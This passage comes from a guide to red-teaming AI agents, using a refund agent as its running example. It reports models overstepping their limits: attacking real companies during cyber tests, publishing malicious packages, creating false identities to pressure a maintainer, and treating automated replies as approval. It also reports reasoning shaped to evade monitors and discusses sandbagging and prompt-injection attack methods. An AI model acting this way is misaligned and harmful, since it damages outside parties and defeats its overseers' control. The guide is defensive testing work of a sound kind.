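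When testers examine permissions, they should not rely on a barrier that holds only because the current model lacks the skill to get round it, since it may fail when the model is upgraded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test on a simulated company network that had strong protections and no planted route for an attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show that a deployed agent would break into a well-defended company.

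An agent's memory includes summaries of its current work as well as any database of past conversations. When an agent works for hours, the text it accumulates exceeds what its model can read at once, so the software replaces earlier steps with a summary, called a compaction message. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that such summaries are a key part of most long-running uses of models. A red team should check whether the summaries preserve the agent's restrictions. If the summary of a long complaint records that the customer is owed money but omits the refund limit, the model continues without that instruction.

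Monitoring is harder to judge from a count of findings. FAR.AI, a safety research group, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses and acts for its user, and found only three partial vulnerabilities. VentureBeat reported that FAR.AI still criticized the product for relying heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. Reading a model's reasoning has since become a less certain way to monitor it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra controls what appears in its written reasoning better than its predecessor did. OpenAI says this evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. An approver should therefore ask how many staged violations the monitor catches from the agent's actions alone.

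A useful drill for a stop control is to stop the refund agent while payments are in the queue and another agent is working on a subtask, then check an hour later whether any payments or other work continued after the stop. An easy mistake is to press the button while the agent is idle, which shows only that the button works.

### Why testers study the trajectory

A *trajectory* is the ordered record of what the agent observed and did. Zhu and Yang write it as τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T), where o_t is what the agent could see at step t and a_t is the action it took, including any tool call and its arguments. In one possible trajectory, the refund agent reads the order, reads the planted note, requests an over-limit refund, receives a rejection, and politely tells the customer that the refund needs approval. A tester who saw only that last message would miss the over-limit request and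 record a success.

The intermediate steps also help testers find stronger attacks. In Zhu and Yang's method, TrajRed, testers first write the sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's aim. A model then generates attacks, and the method scores each one by how far it moves the agent along that sequence. An attack that gets the agent through three of four steps is a better starting point for the next attempt than one the agent ignores, although both failed. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the harmful objective, by whatever route.

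Zhu and Yang tested TrajRed on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates work such as banking, travel planning and office communication. On the tasks based on Slack, a workplace messaging service, TrajRed succeeded in 77.1% of attempts, compared with 58.3% for the strongest earlier automatic method. A team that judged its attacks only by their final result would have underestimated how vulnerable the agent was on these tasks.

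Trajectories also show how an agent reached an apparently good result. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators who counted only captured targets would mistake cheating for skill. The shop could make a similar mistake if it judged its agent by the number of complaints closed, since the agent might close some by paying customers who had no claim.

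Long trajectories take a long time to read, so evaluators often use other models to sort them. Souly and colleagues used AI judges and checked them against human review, but their tools sometimes missed passages in which Astra identified its surroundings as simulated, because its reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. They improved the measurement by assessing each message separately. A red team that relies on automated reading should have people read a sample of the runs that the software marked as clean.

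The record should also include evidence from outside the agent. The agent's log may contain a refund request and a message confirming it, but only the payment server can show whether money moved. A complete trajectory therefore includes the server's responses, each approver's decision and the state of the accounts afterwards.

### Refusal and enforcement

Suppose the testers ask the refund agent a hundred times to exceed its limit, and the model declines every time. The payment server never receives an over-limit request, so the test doesn't show whether the server would block one if a new wording or a new version of the model later led to it.

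A model's refusals can vary with phrasing, conversation length or chance. *Enforcement* is a check outside the model that applies to every action, whatever the model's reasons for it. To test enforcement, the red team bypasses the model and sends the forbidden request directly to the server with the agent's credentials. The test takes a few minutes and shows clearly whether the server blocks the request. It also shows whether an attacker who stole those credentials could carry out the forbidden action.

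It is a mistake to treat a blocked action as evidence that the model behaved well. If an agent attempts a hundred improper refunds a day and the server rejects them all, a single configuration error could cause a large loss. The red team's report should state separately how often the model attempts the action under attack and how often the safeguards let an attempt through. If the model attempts an over-limit refund in 15% of attacked runs and the check misses 2% of those attempts, then 0.3% of attacked runs end in an improper payment. This multiplication is valid only if the testers measured the 2% on the kinds of request the model actually makes.

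A low rate of harmful attempts can also result from a lack of skill. Zhu and Yang point out that weaker agents may appear safe because they cannot complete the attacker's task. An approver can check for this by testing the agent on legitimate tasks of similar difficulty. If it often fails those too, its clean record under attack is little evidence that a more capable replacement would be safe.

### What attack-success figures measure

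The US government's January 2025 exercise is now dated as evidence about models, but it is still a good warning about benchmarks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used AgentDojo to test an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for this agent, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. The agent had not changed, so the 11% mostly reflected how poorly the old attacks suited it.

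The average success rate also rose from 57% to 80% when the institute tried each attack 25 times. An attacker who can send the shop 25 notes for free can do the same, so a test with one attempt per attack would understate the danger.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a much larger exercise, a public competition in which participants sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 agents across 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attacks, or about one in thirty, led to a policy violation. The competition counted every submission, including weak and experimental ones, while the 81% in the government exercise was the success rate of the best attack that specialists had found. The much lower rate therefore doesn't mean that the competition's agents were many times safer.

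An attack-success rate means little unless the reader knows who wrote the attacks, whether they could adapt them to this system, how many tries they had, and which safeguards were on. An attack method that works most of the time is strong evidence of a weakness, but a low average success rate across many attacks is much weaker evidence of safety, because a real attacker would keep using the one that works.

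### The Astra simulation

In a September 2026 simulation, AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders when its assigned task proved too hard. Souly and colleagues produced 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with up to 200 turns per run. Each scenario placed the model in a cybersecurity exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other models simulated the results of every tool call, so no action could reach a real system. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity.

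AISI tested whether models would attempt a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with outside software that the target depends on. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of scenarios. Some runs ended before the model could get past an early obstacle, so longer runs might have produced higher figures. AISI designed the scenarios to draw out this behaviour, so its figures don't estimate how often Astra would do the same in ordinary use.

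The instructions made a large difference. In the original runs, they listed certain networks as in scope, but not the public internet. AISI took the ten scenarios that most often provoked out-of-scope behaviour and added one sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The shop should include such a sentence in its prompt but should not rely on it where one breach would be serious.

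The simulation also showed that an agent can treat an automated reply as approval. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. No person was there to answer, so the software always sent a standard message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated that message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. If the refund agent asks for approval in a chat window, a timeout message or an automatic reply could have the same effect. The payment server should require an approval record that names the person, the order and the amount. Testers can check this by leaving a request unanswered.

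The main doubt about these results comes from *simulation awareness*, because a model may behave differently once it recognises a test. Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real and sometimes justified an attack by saying they were artificial. Souly and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the behaviour. They also found that Astra attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that it claimed to find errors in the simulation that did not exist, such as a missing character in a complete string. For an approver, the breach of scope still counts against the model, because the instructions applied whether or not the network was real. It is not known how often Astra would breach its scope outside a simulation.

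OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may respect boundaries better in most situations and still do worse when every permitted route has failed and an unpermitted one seems open. A shop replacing Sol with Astra could not tell from either ranking whether its refund agent would become safer, so it would have to test the new configuration on its own hard cases.

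AISI ran its test with the classifiers off, so the results show the model's tendency to behave this way but cannot show how much of the behaviour OpenAI's safeguards would have stopped. AISI thought the safeguards would probably have blocked much of it, but confirming that would require a separate test with them on.

### Testing the rules between agents

When several agents work together, the rules that divide work and blame among them can cause harm even if each agent passes its own tests. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, July 2026) proposes a way to isolate that effect. The tester keeps the agents, their goals and the task fixed, changes one rule, and attributes any change in the group's behaviour to that rule. The experiment also repeats the comparison with different models.

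Chen used a game in which three agents each hold some resources and decide how much to contribute towards a shared target. If they fall short, one of five rules determines who is eliminated. Elimination stands for a penalty such as throttling or shutdown. One rule eliminates nobody until the final round, then eliminates everyone if the target is still unmet. The other four eliminate one agent after each failed round: a random one, one chosen by vote, the poorest or the richest. Seven sets of agents, each built on a different model, played 33,924 games across 228 combinations of starting resources and targets.

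Changing only the rule changed the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model, and no rule was safest for every model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, no agents were eliminated under the rule that waits until the final round, but 58% were when the richest agent was at risk. With Gemini 3 Pro, putting the richest agent at risk was the safest rule, with 9% eliminated, compared with 41% under the rule that waits until the final round. An organisation that changes models but keeps its old rules could therefore make a safe system dangerous.

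A further test with GPT-5.1 changed only the wording of the rule. An agent with the least resources was eliminated in 81% of single-round games when the wording made clear that the poorest would bear the loss, but in only 22% when the rule had the same effect without specifying who would lose. Over three rounds, the rate for the hidden version reached 65%, as agents worked out the rule from what happened to the others. Hiding a bad incentive from agents therefore protects against it only temporarily.

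This is a simple game, with no communication between agents and only one kind of loss, and some of the models were small or old by the time Chen published. The percentages do not transfer to a shop, but the shop can use the same method by running its own agents under two versions of a rule. Suppose one agent sorts complaints, another pays refunds and a third checks for fraud, and the shop cuts the budget of whichever agent causes a missed target. The testers could replace that cut with a shared penalty and see whether the sorting agent stops passing its hardest cases to the fraud checker. Chen recommends repeating such tests after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rule.

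### Three published lists

A team can check its plan for gaps against published lists of threats. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* in 2025, which has twelve categories of tests. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, followed in December 2025 with its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The categories in both documents match the layers roughly as follows.

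| Layer | Cloud Security Alliance | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and untrusted inputs | Goal and instruction manipulation; hallucination exploitation | Agent goal hijack; rogue agents |
| Tools | Critical system interaction; supply chain and dependencies; resource exhaustion | Tool misuse; unexpected code execution; supply chain |
| Credentials | Authorization and control hijacking | Identity and privilege abuse |
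| Memory and retrieval | Memory and context manipulation; knowledge base poisoning | Memory and context poisoning |
| Links between agents | Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | Insecure communication between agents; cascading failures |
| Human approval | Checker out of the loop | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| Monitoring | Untraceability | No separate entry |
| Stopping and reversal | Impact chain and blast radius, in part | No separate entry |

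The two lists cover largely the same attacks but differ in how they treat what happens afterwards. OWASP ranks failures, so it includes weak monitoring or the lack of a way to reverse actions only as something that makes another failure worse. A team that based its test plan on OWASP's ten entries might never test the stop button. The Alliance's guide is a better basis for a plan because it treats lost traceability and the spread of damage as separate subjects for testing. OWASP's shorter list is easier to use when explaining priorities to people outside the security team.

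The third document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, is for a wider audience. Six cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it on 1 May 2026. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, highlights three risks: privilege escalation, emergent behaviours and accountability gaps. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* page adds that the document covers risks from the agent's own behaviour as well as outside threats, including those that arise through components, integrations and downstream use. Privilege escalation falls under credentials, and emergent behaviour can appear in almost any layer. Accountability gaps concern the organisation as much as the software, and a red team would have to look for them by asking who is accountable for each action in a trajectory.

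The agencies advise organisations that run agents to withhold broad access, layer defences, and carry out threat modelling, continuous monitoring and regular assessments. They call for testing, but the Alliance's guide is more useful for deciding what to test.

### An engagement from plan to retest

A government exercise in July 2025 shows why testers need to follow a weakness across layers. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent with early access that helped its team understand the architecture, and later tested the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two conventional security vulnerabilities and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with an agent hijack to produce an attack that succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker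 control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. Testers who examined the conventional software and the model separately could easily have dismissed both weaknesses.

The refund agent illustrates a full engagement here, with invented numbers. The team begins with a *threat model*, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. The team assumes the attacker is a customer with a valid account who wants money, can write notes and upload receipts, and has no help from staff. The exercise excludes dishonest employees, and the team must say so in its report, or the approver may assume that the team considered them.

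The test plan then fixes the configuration, including the versions of the model, prompt, tools and payment check. It lists the claims to test and defines a failure as any payment above the limit without a valid approval. The team runs 200 attacks on a copy of the system with dummy accounts. In 30 runs the model requests an over-limit refund, and the server rejects all 30. In four of those runs, the model then pays the customer through an old tool for issuing goodwill credits.

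The team traces the trajectories to the credit tool. It calls the tool directly with the agent's credentials and confirms that the tool's server accepts any amount, so the weakness does not depend on fooling the model. In the finding, the team records the configuration, the type of note, the four trajectories and the direct call. It also includes the 26 runs in which the model requested too much but no money moved, because they show how much the shop depends on the server.

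The product manager proposes a new line in the prompt telling the agent not to use credits in place of refunds. This would probably reduce the number of cases from four, but the direct call would still succeed. A better fix is to set one limit on the server for refunds and credits combined, and to remove the credit tool from the agent's permissions unless the agent needs it for another task.

For the retest, the team first repeats the original attacks and the direct call. A repair will often pass these tests because its designers knew about those attacks. Zhu and Yang, for example, built a guard from the dangerous trajectories TrajRed had found, and TrajRed's success rate fell to 0.0% without harming the agent's legitimate work. That is a good result against known attacks, but the government exercise of January 2025 showed how much results can change when people write new attacks for a particular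 agent. The shop's testers should therefore also write new attacks with full knowledge of the repair. They should test the other tools that give customers something of value, such as vouchers, and confirm that honest customers still get their refunds.

Suppose the server check now blocks every improper payment, but the agent sends every rejected request to the approval queue, which grows from 40 items a day to 300. The approvers then have less time for each decision than they had in the original test, so the team has to test them again with the longer queue before it closes the finding.

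## Keeping the test within bounds and on record

A red team has to provoke the failures it is looking for, so a careless test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If the shop's test copy of the refund agent still holds a working key to the payment provider, a successful attack pays out real money. Tests of hacking ability carry a greater risk, because evaluators tell a model to break into something and often switch off its safeguards first. In 2026, during such tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

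### Rules of engagement

*Rules of engagement* are the agreed limits on a red team's work. Security firms have long written them for penetration tests. A commentary in SC Media lists the usual terms, which cover targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions, what to do if live data is encountered, and how long to keep evidence. In an agent test, the rules have to constrain the agent as well as the testers, because the agent chooses many of the actions.

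| Rule | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted targets | The test copy, with its own orders, payment server and approval queue; everything else is out of bounds, including the live shop |
| Credentials | Keys made for the test, which open only the copy and expire when it ends |
| Safeguards | Which filters and checks the testers may switch off, and who agreed to it |
| Stop conditions | Any contact with an outside system, any real customer's data, or a monitor that stops working |
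| Contacts | Someone at the shop, the testing firm and the model vendor who will answer at once, and someone who will tell any outsider the test affects |
| Data handling | Invented customers only; where the logs go, who may read them and when the testers delete them |

Three US agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise operators to send any network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted destinations, and to plant markers that reveal when an agent has left its bounds. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a run starts. The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes often, according to National Law Review's *When the AI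 Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). Whoever approves the run therefore needs more than a network diagram as proof that the isolation works.

Testers can log in to the machine the agent will use and try to contact a server of their own on the internet, look up an outside address, install a software package and send an email. Each attempt should fail and set off an alarm. They then start a harmless task and stop it to confirm that the stop works. They need to repeat all these tests after any later change to the network.

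Testers also have to check the names in the scenario. An invented customer may have an email address that belongs to a real person, who then receives a message about a refund. A check can go out of date because people keep registering new domains. Testers can avoid collisions by registering every domain they use, which also keeps the scenario realistic.

### Open internet by mistake

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, all involving test environments of Irregular, a company that tests AI models for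 security risks.

Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the model could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were connected to the internet.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not easily reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed on PyPI, a public registry, for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned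 roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

These runs are also poor evidence of what Anthropic wanted to measure. A capture-the-flag score is informative because the designers know what the challenge requires. A model that leaves the challenge and guesses its way into a poorly protected website hasn't attempted it, so the score shows neither success nor failure at it. Attacking a target that the model believes is part of an exercise also doesn't show that it would knowingly attack a real company.

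That excuse is weaker for some of the models than for others. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it did not stop. Mythos 5 noted early that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed 2026. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also warns against ranking the three models, since each faced a different scenario.

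Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic's total includes runs of many other challenges, so the rate in the affected scenarios was presumably higher. An organization that connected an agent to the internet by mistake could not rely on the overall rate.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single scenario. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company's database. Irregular had checked the company's invented name but missed a little-known domain that matched it. The instructions gave the internal addresses of the simulated target, but in a few runs the model targeted the real domain, often hundreds of turns into the exercise.

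This account fits the Opus 4.7 runs but doesn't explain the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets, which Anthropic places in other scenarios. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) relays a complaint by Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, that Irregular's wording made several compromises sound like one. For Irregular's clients, one scenario needs repair if the name was at fault, but every test that ran with the open connection needs review if the connection was at fault, as Anthropic's account suggests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search raised Anthropic's count to four incidents, all in evaluations that the same partner had built.

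Other developers had also used Irregular. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had exploited a real website and used credentials it found to operate the site. Meta acknowledged a breach in August. An unnamed source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed the breached company's internal systems. If so, that company would have had to find and undo the changes, which is harder than replacing a stolen password.

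Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The model guessed a password at a company that shared its name with the test's fictional target, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. It then searched for the name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it made no announcement because the model had stopped itself each time and the safety checks had worked. Stopping counts in the model's favour, but the containment had failed because the model had already entered all three companies' systems.

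### Open internet on purpose

AISI deliberately gave the models internet access in its July 2026 evaluation. It also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models at their most capable. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, with seven models, that compared an existing simulated network with a new one. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

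In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created false identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The activity began on 25 July, during an evaluation that had no real-time monitoring. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within about an hour.

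Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%, contained an unsanctioned action. This figure does not measure the model's natural rate of misconduct, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

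A mistake in the prompt also led the agent, in some runs, to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going out of scope. Those runs can't fairly count as failures of skill, and they make the misconduct harder to interpret. But AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so the mistake does not explain all of it. It is also unclear what the agent believed was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent judged in its reasoning that GitHub was probably genuine, yet apparently treated the developers there as part of the scenario.

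The Irregular cases show a need for better checks before a run. Such checks would not have helped AISI, because they would have confirmed that the internet was on, as intended. AISI needed to reconsider whether internet access was still an acceptable risk as models improved, and it admits that it did not do so quickly enough. It now requires a justification for internet access each time and is building monitoring that can block actions during a run. If the shop's red team needs one outside service, it is safer to permit only that service and record who approved it.

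### Who answers for the harm

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged missed checks on both sides but said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That commitment does not settle who must pay a victim.

In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. The case for liability is fairly strong because the developer supplies the model, agrees to remove its safeguards and chooses the tester.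 Even if the developer did not control the tester's network, it could have asked for proof of isolation before handing over the model.

A contract can divide the cost between developer and tester, but the owner of the hacked website never signed it. The rules of engagement should therefore name one party to contact and compensate outsiders, and let the developer and tester settle their shares afterward. In the shop's case, that party should be the shop, which ordered the test.

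Anyone harmed by a test also needs to be told quickly. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a TechRadar column by an executive of the security company Mitiga, objects that the federal practices address the organizations that run tests but not the outsiders they harm. It counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. In one case, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach.

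### The test record

Months after a test, an approver may need to know exactly what the testers ran. The SC Media commentary proposes a dated record of every run, covering:

- the version of the test environment, and the network access it actually had
- the list of targets
- the model and its safeguards as they ran
- whether other customers shared the environment
- where the evidence is stored

For the refund agent, the record should also include the rest of the configuration from the test plan, the name of the person who approved the run, and every change made during the engagement. The full logs should be kept with the record.

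The entry should record what access was actually available, based on the testers' own attempts to get out of the test environment. Anthropic's prompt wrongly said there was no internet, and a record copied from it would have repeated the mistake.

Irregular has published a design for part of such a record. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, which ties each evaluation to a timestamped snapshot of the challenges, system versions, setups and scoring rules. The snapshot is meant to keep scores comparable as real systems change, but it would also help to trace a fault.

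Tracing matters because a tester may discover a fault while working for another client. Suppose the shop's testing firm learns in April that its test environment ran an old version of the payment check for three weeks in January. The 200 attacks in the shop's test may have targeted a check the shop no longer uses. Most contracts would not require the firm to tell the shop, because nobody stole the shop's data or misused its credentials.

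The commentary suggests two clauses to close this gap. One would require the tester to notify every customer whose runs used a materially faulty environment, no matter whose test revealed the fault. The other would let the customer require the tester to check its past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result. Both proposals come from one columnist, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a US government workshop also saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification.

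Testers would have to keep records for longer, but clients usually want them to delete sensitive material promptly. The shop can reduce this conflict by taking the full logs itself and leaving the tester with only the configuration record and run numbers, which contain no customer data.

### Evaluators as targets

A red team's computers store working attacks and credentials, and sometimes give access to unreleased models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that between March and June the nonprofit had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its keys may give access to models without their usual safeguards, which would be valuable to a criminal.

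The two attacks on METR mentioned earlier began with ordinary lapses. In March, according to METR (2026), a researcher was running agents through a web application, largely written by AI, on a personal cloud server. A flaw silently disabled the application's login check. An attacker found the site, asked an agent there for its API key (the credential that gives access to a model provider) and used the key for three weeks, stealing usage worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely involve heavy usage and produce strange errors, and because the usage was free and had no spending limit.

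In May, while attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database of evaluation results. The database was not supposed to hold anything sensitive, but it contained some sensitive model data. An independent researcher reported the flaw and METR paid a bounty. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

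METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, shortened the life of credentials and added alerts for unusual spending. The shop should ask its red team for similar protections before handing anything over. It can also limit any damage by issuing keys with a spending cap and cancelling them the day the test ends.

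## From findings to an estimate of residual risk

At the end of the engagement, the shop has a list of findings, a repaired system and a count of attacks that no longer work. The accepting authority still needs an estimate of how often the refund agent could cause each kind of harm and how bad that harm would be, and needs to know how much the estimate depends on assumptions. This requires some statistics, a model of how failures lead to losses, and an argument, usually the weakest part, that the tests resembled real use.

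### What a clean test can show

Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts to push an over-limit refund through the repaired system, and all of them fail. The true success rate could be zero, or it could be low enough for 300 attempts to miss. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

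(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 0.99%. For n attempts, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a run of this length with no successes would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

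Showing that the failure rate is lower takes many more trials. Srivastava calculates that it takes 29 clean trials to bound the rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The shop therefore has to decide what rate it could tolerate before deciding how long to test.

A rate of 1% per attempt is also less safe than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. So even after 300 clean trials, the shop can't rule out a success rate of 1%, which would give a customer who sends 100 planted notes a 63% chance of getting paid at least once. Keeping the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5% requires a rate of about 0.05%, and the shop would need more than 5,800 clean trials to demonstrate it. Limiting each customer to five attempts would take much less work. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one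 success in five attempts is just under 5%, although a customer with several accounts could get round the limit.

### Why the real risk can be higher

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the attacks the system will face. Attackers who adapt break the second assumption, as the red teamers did when they used new attacks in the US government exercise of January 2025. A bound calculated from the old attacks would have applied only to those attacks. Srivastava adds that people change how often they attack in response to the system and its safeguards, so a result holds only for the level of attack effort and the system version tested.

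The first assumption fails when trials are correlated. Suppose the 300 attempts consisted of ten different notes, each sent 30 times. If a given note either always works or never does, the team has in effect run only ten trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%. Models vary from run to run, so the appropriate bound probably lies between these figures. A report should give the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of runs. Otherwise, readers will assume the lower bound.

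Safeguards can fail together too. In one of Srivastava's examples, one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%. If the failures are independent, both fail 2% of the time. If the cases that defeat the first also defeat the second, both fail 10% of the time. Without evidence of independence, the estimate should use the full range from 0% to 10%. The shop would have this problem if its human approver relied on a summary written by the same model that had just been misled by the planted note.

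More trials do not help when a model recognises that it is being tested. It might behave better than it would in use, or deliberately underperform to hide an ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A test result supports a claim only to the extent that the result is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model that lacks a dangerous ability fails the test 99% of the time, and a model that has the ability but hides it fails 95% of the time. A failure is then only 1.04 times as likely from the first model as from the second, so it is almost no evidence that the ability is missing.

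A bound applies only to the configuration the team tested. If the vendor replaces the model, the shop can't reuse the old trials that measured how often the model obeys planted notes. Direct tests of the payment server may still apply if nobody has changed the server and the results didn't depend on the model.

### From failure to loss

A failure rate is only one part of a loss estimate. Srivastava separates three factors:

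E[L | A] = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A]

Here A is the configured system, F is a failure of one stated kind in one session, H is harm that follows after the safeguards have acted, and S is the severity of that harm in a measurable unit such as pounds. The left side is the expected loss per session. The equation follows from the definitions of probability, but each factor needs its own evidence. Testers can estimate the first factor by running the agent in realistic conditions and the second by forcing failures against the safeguards. The third requires records of what such harms cost.

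Srivastava illustrates the arithmetic with a fictional agent in three configurations. All the values are invented, and the currency is arbitrary.

| Configuration | Chance of failure | Chance that a failure causes harm | Average severity | Expected loss per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No independent limit | 0.04 | 0.80 | 60 | 1.92 |
| Limit checked on the server | 0.04 | 0.01 | 70 | 0.028 |
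| Server check and reduced authority | 0.03 | 0.005 | 60 | 0.009 |

The server check does not change the failure rate, because the model makes the same mistakes as before. The average severity rises from 60 to 70 because the few harms that get past the check are the larger ones. An analyst who assumed that the check affected only the number of harms would slightly underestimate the loss.

His refund agent, a separate example that also uses invented results, shows how little a small number of trials can establish. In 20 scenarios with a planted note, the agent made three tool calls above the limit. The observed rate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from 3.2% to 37.9%. The builders then forced 25 over-limit calls, and none resulted in a payment. The upper bound on the payment rate was still 13.7%, above the 10% threshold set in advance, so the claim that the server blocks such calls remained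 unresolved.

After the builders added an independent authorization check on the server, a separate team forced 60 more calls. Again none went through, and the upper bound on the success rate fell to 6.0%, which was low enough for a limited pilot. Another 60 attempts to see a different customer's data also failed, giving the same bound. Staff intervened in time in all ten drills, but that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

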